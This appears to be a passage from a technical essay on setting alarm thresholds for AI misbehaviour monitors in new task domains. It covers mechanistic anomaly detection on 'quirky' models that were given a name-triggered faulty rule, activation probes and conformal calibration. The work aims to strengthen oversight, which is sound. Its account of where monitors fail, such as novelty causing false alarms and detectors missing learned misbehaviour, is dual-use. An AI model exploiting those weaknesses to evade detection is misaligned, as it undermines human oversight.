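No existing threshold is right for a transcript from a new kind of task, because nobody has collected benign scores for that kind of task. Using an existing threshold anyway can produce more or fewer false alarms than intended. The Iris probe raised fewer false alarms on SWE-chat, an outside collection, than on the traffic it was calibrated on. Anomaly detectors are more likely to raise too many, because they measure how unfamiliar a case is.

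### Looking for unusual processing

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual processing inside a model instead of unusual text. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes finding the normal reason for a pattern in trusted data, then testing whether that reason still applies to each new input. For example, a camera normally shows a diamond in a vault because the diamond is there, but it could also show one because a thief has tampered with the camera.

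Nobody can yet write down such reasons for a large language model, so experiments measure how far a model's internal activity is from its activity on trusted cases. Johnston and colleagues did this with their "quirky" models, which answer either correctly or by a faulty rule, depending on a name in the prompt. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions about arithmetic, geography, science and other subjects, using 16 names resembling "Alice" for correct answers and 16 resembling "Bob" for the faulty rule.

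The trusted set used questions from the easiest quarter and four of the Alice-like names. The test set used questions from the hardest quarter and twelve other names of each kind. Even a benign test case therefore had an unfamiliar name, question and level of difficulty.

Johnston and colleagues combined several kinds of internal features with several scoring rules. Some detectors used activations. Others used attribution, an estimate of how much the model's answer would change if part of its computation were replaced. The scoring rules included the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor. These are the AUROCs by task, averaged over detectors:

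| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.804 | 0.524 |
| Logical inference | 0.736 | 0.529 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |

Three of Llama's poor results are weak evidence about the detectors, because Llama hardly learned the faulty behaviour on hemispheres, inference or science. But Llama did learn the behaviour on populations and sentiment, and the detectors still did no better than chance. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2*, from the research group behind these experiments, reports that the detectors' performance depended on the distance between the average activations for the two kinds of name, which was smaller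 in Llama.

Trying more detectors did not solve the problem. The AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a 0.97 correlation across tasks and layers, so both detectors tended to fail on the same tasks. According to EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, attribution methods did not consistently beat methods that use only activations.

### When novelty looks like misbehaviour

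Some of the detectors' successes may have come from recognising names. The original quirky data used only "Alice" and "Bob", and EleutherAI's *mad research update* gives an average AUROC of 0.95 for a simple detector on that data. When Johnston and colleagues added more names, the Mahalanobis detector for Mistral did worse, or no better, on every task except modular addition. The modular addition result is itself suspect, because the detectors separated the two groups of prompts well even though Mistral's behaviour on that task barely depended on the name.

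The detectors also did not depend on the model giving a wrong answer. For Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.828 on questions where the correct and faulty rules give the same answer, and 0.790 where they differ. Mechanistic anomaly detection is partly meant to catch models that reach a right answer in a bad way. But a reviewer who sees a correct answer and an unfamiliar name cannot tell whether the alarm was justified.

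Even a high AUROC would not have shown that the threshold would work on the hard questions. If all the hard questions scored far above the trusted set, the AUROC would be unaffected, but a threshold that flags 1% of the easy trusted questions might flag most of the hard benign ones. Such a shift can be large. In the science questions, more than 99% of the easy ones had the answer "true", and more than 99% of the hard ones "false".

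Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, measure similarity differently. They make many small changes to a model's weights and record how its loss on each case changes. If the loss on a new case rises and falls with the losses on trusted cases, the model is probably processing them in the same way. The method separated Alice from Bob perfectly on addition, but the test questions were no harder than the training questions, and each character had only one name. In an image model, pictures that were merely unfamiliar also formed their own clusters, away from the normal ones.

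Keenan and colleagues suggest setting the threshold from the trusted set or from running statistics of recent scores. The first option assumes that benign cases in a new domain score as they do in the trusted set. The second adapts to the new domain, but would also adapt to any misbehaviour that was common there.

### Widening the threshold

Empirical Bayes treats a new domain as another draw from the population that produced the known ones. With no data from the new domain, shrinkage gives all the weight to the overall mean, so the best estimate of the benign mean is the average over known domains. The threshold must also allow for how much domains differ. A benign transcript from a new domain has a total variance of σ² + τ², the variance within domains plus the variance between them. For a 1% false-positive rate,

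cut = overall mean + 2.33 × √(σ² + τ²)

In the invented example, the benign means are 0, 1 and 1.5. Their average is 0.83 and their variance is 0.58, so the cut is 0.83 + 2.33 × √1.58, or 3.76. Ignoring the differences between domains would give 3.16.

The 1% false-positive rate is an average over the new domains that might appear. If the model is right, half of them will have a rate below 0.17%, but about 22% will have a rate above 1%. A new domain with a benign mean of 2.5 would have a rate of 10%. To keep the rate at or below 1% in 95% of new domains, the operator would need a cut of 4.42, which would lower the detection rate in a typical new domain (benign mean 0.83) from 53% to 28%.

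Three domains are also far too few to estimate the spread. The 95% confidence interval for τ runs from 0.40 to 4.8, which puts the cut between 3.3 and 12.2. With 30 domains and the same estimated spread, the cut would be between 3.6 and 4.2. The calculation also treats the overall mean as known. Allowing for the error in estimating it from three domains raises the cut from 3.76 to about 3.93.

### A guarantee that counts domains

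All of these figures assume normal distributions, both within domains and between them. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) replaces this assumption with hierarchical exchangeability. It requires that the groups (here, domains), including the new one, are equally likely to occur in any order, and that the same is true of the cases within each group.

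Their method, hierarchical conformal prediction, gives every calibration group the same weight, however many cases it has. For a monitor, let r_k(t) be the share of benign transcripts in domain k that score above t. With K calibration domains and a false-positive limit of α, the threshold is the lowest t for which

(1 + r_1(t) + … + r_K(t)) / (K + 1) ≤ α

This is the empirical p-value's rule with domains in place of transcripts. The added 1 is for the new domain, whose benign transcripts are all assumed to raise alarms. The left side can never be less than 1/(K + 1), so a 10% limit requires at least 9 domains, a 5% limit 19 and a 1% limit 99. More transcripts from the same domains do not lower this minimum. The limit cannot be below about 11% with RAID's eight genres, or below 25% with the three invented domains.

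With exactly 99 calibration domains and a 1% limit on the false-positive rate, the threshold has to be the highest benign score in any of those domains. With 199, the average false-positive rate across the calibration domains can be as high as 0.5%.

The added 1 matters most when there are few groups. Lee and colleagues simulated predictions with a 20% error limit. With ten calibration groups of two cases each, their method had an error rate of 14.5%, while simply averaging over the groups gave 23.4%. With 50 groups of five, the rates were 18.7% and 20.5%.

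Like the empirical Bayes cut, this guarantee is an average over new groups, so an unusual domain can still have a much higher rate. An operator may also find it hard to justify assuming that domains are exchangeable. Companies don't choose new products at random, and a domain may be new because the model can do something that earlier models couldn't. An engineer also can't reach 99 domains by dividing coding into 99 programming languages, because those groups might be exchangeable with a hundredth language but provide almost no evidence about fiction.

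### Subtracting a background

Another approach changes the score so that unfamiliarity matters less. A likelihood ratio compares how probable a case is under a model of one normal class with how probable it is under a background model of everything. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, apply this idea to the Mahalanobis distance:

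relative distance = distance from the nearest known class − distance from all the training data together

Suppose an ordinary case is 40 units from its class and 35 from the background, while an oddly worded one is 90 from its class and 85 from the background. The plain distance more than doubles, but the relative distance is 5 in both cases.

The plain distance adds up contributions from every direction in the activations. In one image test, Ren and colleagues found that 120 directions distinguished new classes from old ones, while the many others mostly added noise. Subtracting the background removed most of that noise. These are some of their AUROCs for detecting cases from unfamiliar classes:

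| Test | Plain distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| Images, model trained from scratch | 0.749 | 0.810 |
| Images, pre-trained transformer | 0.672 | 0.799 |
| Images, same transformer after fine-tuning | 0.944 | 0.931 |
| User requests, pre-trained language model | 0.755 | 0.920 |
| User requests, same model after fine-tuning | 0.979 | 0.976 |
| Genetic sequences, pre-trained model | 0.485 | 0.604 |
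| Genetic sequences, same model after fine-tuning | 0.559 | 0.720 |

Fine-tuning on the known classes removed the advantage for user requests and for this image model, but not for genetic sequences. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had already made most features useful for telling classes apart.

Johnston and colleagues later tried a simplified relative distance in preliminary experiments and dropped it because it did worse than the plain distance. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in its review of earlier work, criticises the relative distance for relying on statistical assumptions that often fail on new data, and for working less well when there are many features.

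These tests also don't match a monitor's job. Ren and colleagues count flagging an unfamiliar class as a success, but a misbehaviour monitor should ignore that class if it is harmless. A background would help a monitor only if it included the harmless variety of the new domain and left out the misbehaviour.

Unlabelled traffic from the new domain could serve as such a background. Johnston and colleagues tested three methods that use unlabelled test cases as well as trusted ones. For Mistral, a likelihood ratio between the two sets had an average AUROC of 0.828, hardly better than the plain distance at 0.816. A mixture model, which extends this ratio by repeatedly re-estimating which test cases are normal, reached only 0.778. Quantum entropy reached 0.936 by giving extra weight to the direction in which test cases vary most compared with trusted ones. But faulty behaviour was common in those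 tests. If only 1 transcript in 1,000 were bad, that direction would probably reflect ordinary variation within the new domain.

The relative distance seems better suited to recognising when a transcript belongs to no known domain. An operator could then send the transcript to a separate procedure instead of treating its novelty as evidence of misbehaviour.

### What a few local examples add

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on about 8,000 synthetic examples to recognise conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences. They then tested the probes on six other data sets, including medical notes, tool use and attempts to provoke harmful replies. They had not used two of the six during development. The probes beat every language-model monitor except the largest on one of these two, but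 did worse than nearly all the monitors on the second. McKenzie and colleagues could not explain the poor result on the second.

For the other four data sets, they continued training the probes on a few examples from each. As few as 32 examples improved the average AUROC, and with more the probes overtook the best prompted monitor. Training on the synthetic data first still helped when 256 examples from the data set were available.

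But half of the 32 examples were high-stakes. To find 16 cases of misbehaviour by random sampling at a prevalence of 0.1%, reviewers would need to read about 16,000 transcripts. The test also measured how well the probes ranked conversations, not whether a threshold carried over. Before this extra training, the probes mostly understated how likely a conversation was to be high-stakes, and by different amounts on different data sets, so a fixed threshold would have corresponded to a different actual likelihood on each.

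Benign examples are much easier to find, and they can correct the threshold directly. Suppose benign transcripts in the new domain have a mean score of 2.5, and a sample of five averages exactly that. Shrinkage lowers the estimated mean to 2.07. With that estimate and an allowance for the remaining uncertainty, the threshold rises from 3.76 to 4.57, and the false-positive rate falls from 10% to 1.9%. With 50 transcripts the rate would be 1.1%, provided that benign scores follow a normal distribution.

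*Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) achieves something similar without assuming a curve. It uses half of the new group's cases to adjust the score to that group and the other half for calibration. The placeholder that Lee and colleagues use for an unseen group then has to cover only the part not yet seen. In a simulation with ten calibration groups and a 5% limit, Lee and colleagues' method could give only infinitely wide intervals, while the new method gave finite ones once it had 14 cases from the new group.

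They also predicted the incomes of recent immigrants in districts of California, with a 10% error limit. Narrower intervals correspond to lower thresholds on a monitor, at which it detects more misbehaviour.

| Cases from the new district | Average width of interval | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (original method) | $531,000 | 1.7% |
| 5 | $316,000 | 3.0% |
| 10 | $248,000 | 3.7% |
| 20 | $175,000 | 6.2% |

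In the simulations, most of the gain came from adjusting the score. With 20 local cases and a 10% limit, the average width fell from 33.5 under the original method to 26.7 when all the cases were used for calibration, and to 13.6 when half were used to adjust the score. This agrees with the invented example, where knowing the new domain's benign mean removes most of the error.

The guarantee still holds on average over groups, and it assumes that a group's size is unrelated to its scores. That may be false for a monitor, because an operator is likely to have the most data from popular products with ordinary uses.

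### Choosing a threshold before the data arrive

The table compares an operator's options for handling the first transcripts from a new domain. It uses the invented example and covers a typical new domain, with a benign mean of 0.83, and an unusual one, with a benign mean of 2.5. The global cut of 3.00 flags 1% of benign traffic in the three known domains combined.

| Rule | False positives, typical | False positives, unusual | Detection, typical | Detection, unusual |
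|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global cut, 3.00 | 1.5% | 31% | 80% | 99% |
| Widened cut, 3.76 | 0.17% | 10% | 53% | 96% |
| Cut for 95% of new domains, 4.42 | 0.02% | 2.8% | 28% | 86% |
| Widened cut updated with five benign transcripts | 0.6% | 1.9% | 69% | 82% |
| Abstention | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The updated row assumes that the average of the five transcripts exactly equals the domain's true mean. Even so, it shows why a little local data is worth collecting. In the typical domain, the data allows a lower threshold, which detects more misbehaviour. In the unusual domain, it prevents most of the false alarms.

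The best rule to start with depends on what an alarm does. If it blocks a reply, the global cut would make the unusual domain nearly unusable. If it only sends the transcript to a monitor that uses more compute, a false-positive rate of 31% may be acceptable. McKenzie and colleagues found that their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-positive rate, but they think probes could work well as a first filter at false-positive rates of 20% to 40%. But the second monitor's false-positive rate in the new domain is also unknown, so people would still have to check some of its decisions.

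If the monitor abstains, another safeguard is needed, as it was for ST-WebAgentBench. Reviewing every transcript or withholding risky tools from the agent could work while the new domain is small, but not for long in a popular product.

A widened threshold combined with random audits from the first day seems the most sensible default. Reading a random sample provides the benign scores needed to update the threshold. It is also the only option here, short of reviewing everything, that can show whether a new domain scores high because the task is unfamiliar or because the model is misbehaving. The threshold can move towards the domain's own as the sample grows, although certifying a 1% false-positive rate would take 299 benign transcripts.

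Each audited domain also improves the starting point for the next. Adding the unusual domain to the other three would raise the overall mean to 1.25 and the variance between domains to 1.08. The widened cut for the next new domain would then be 4.61 instead of 3.76.
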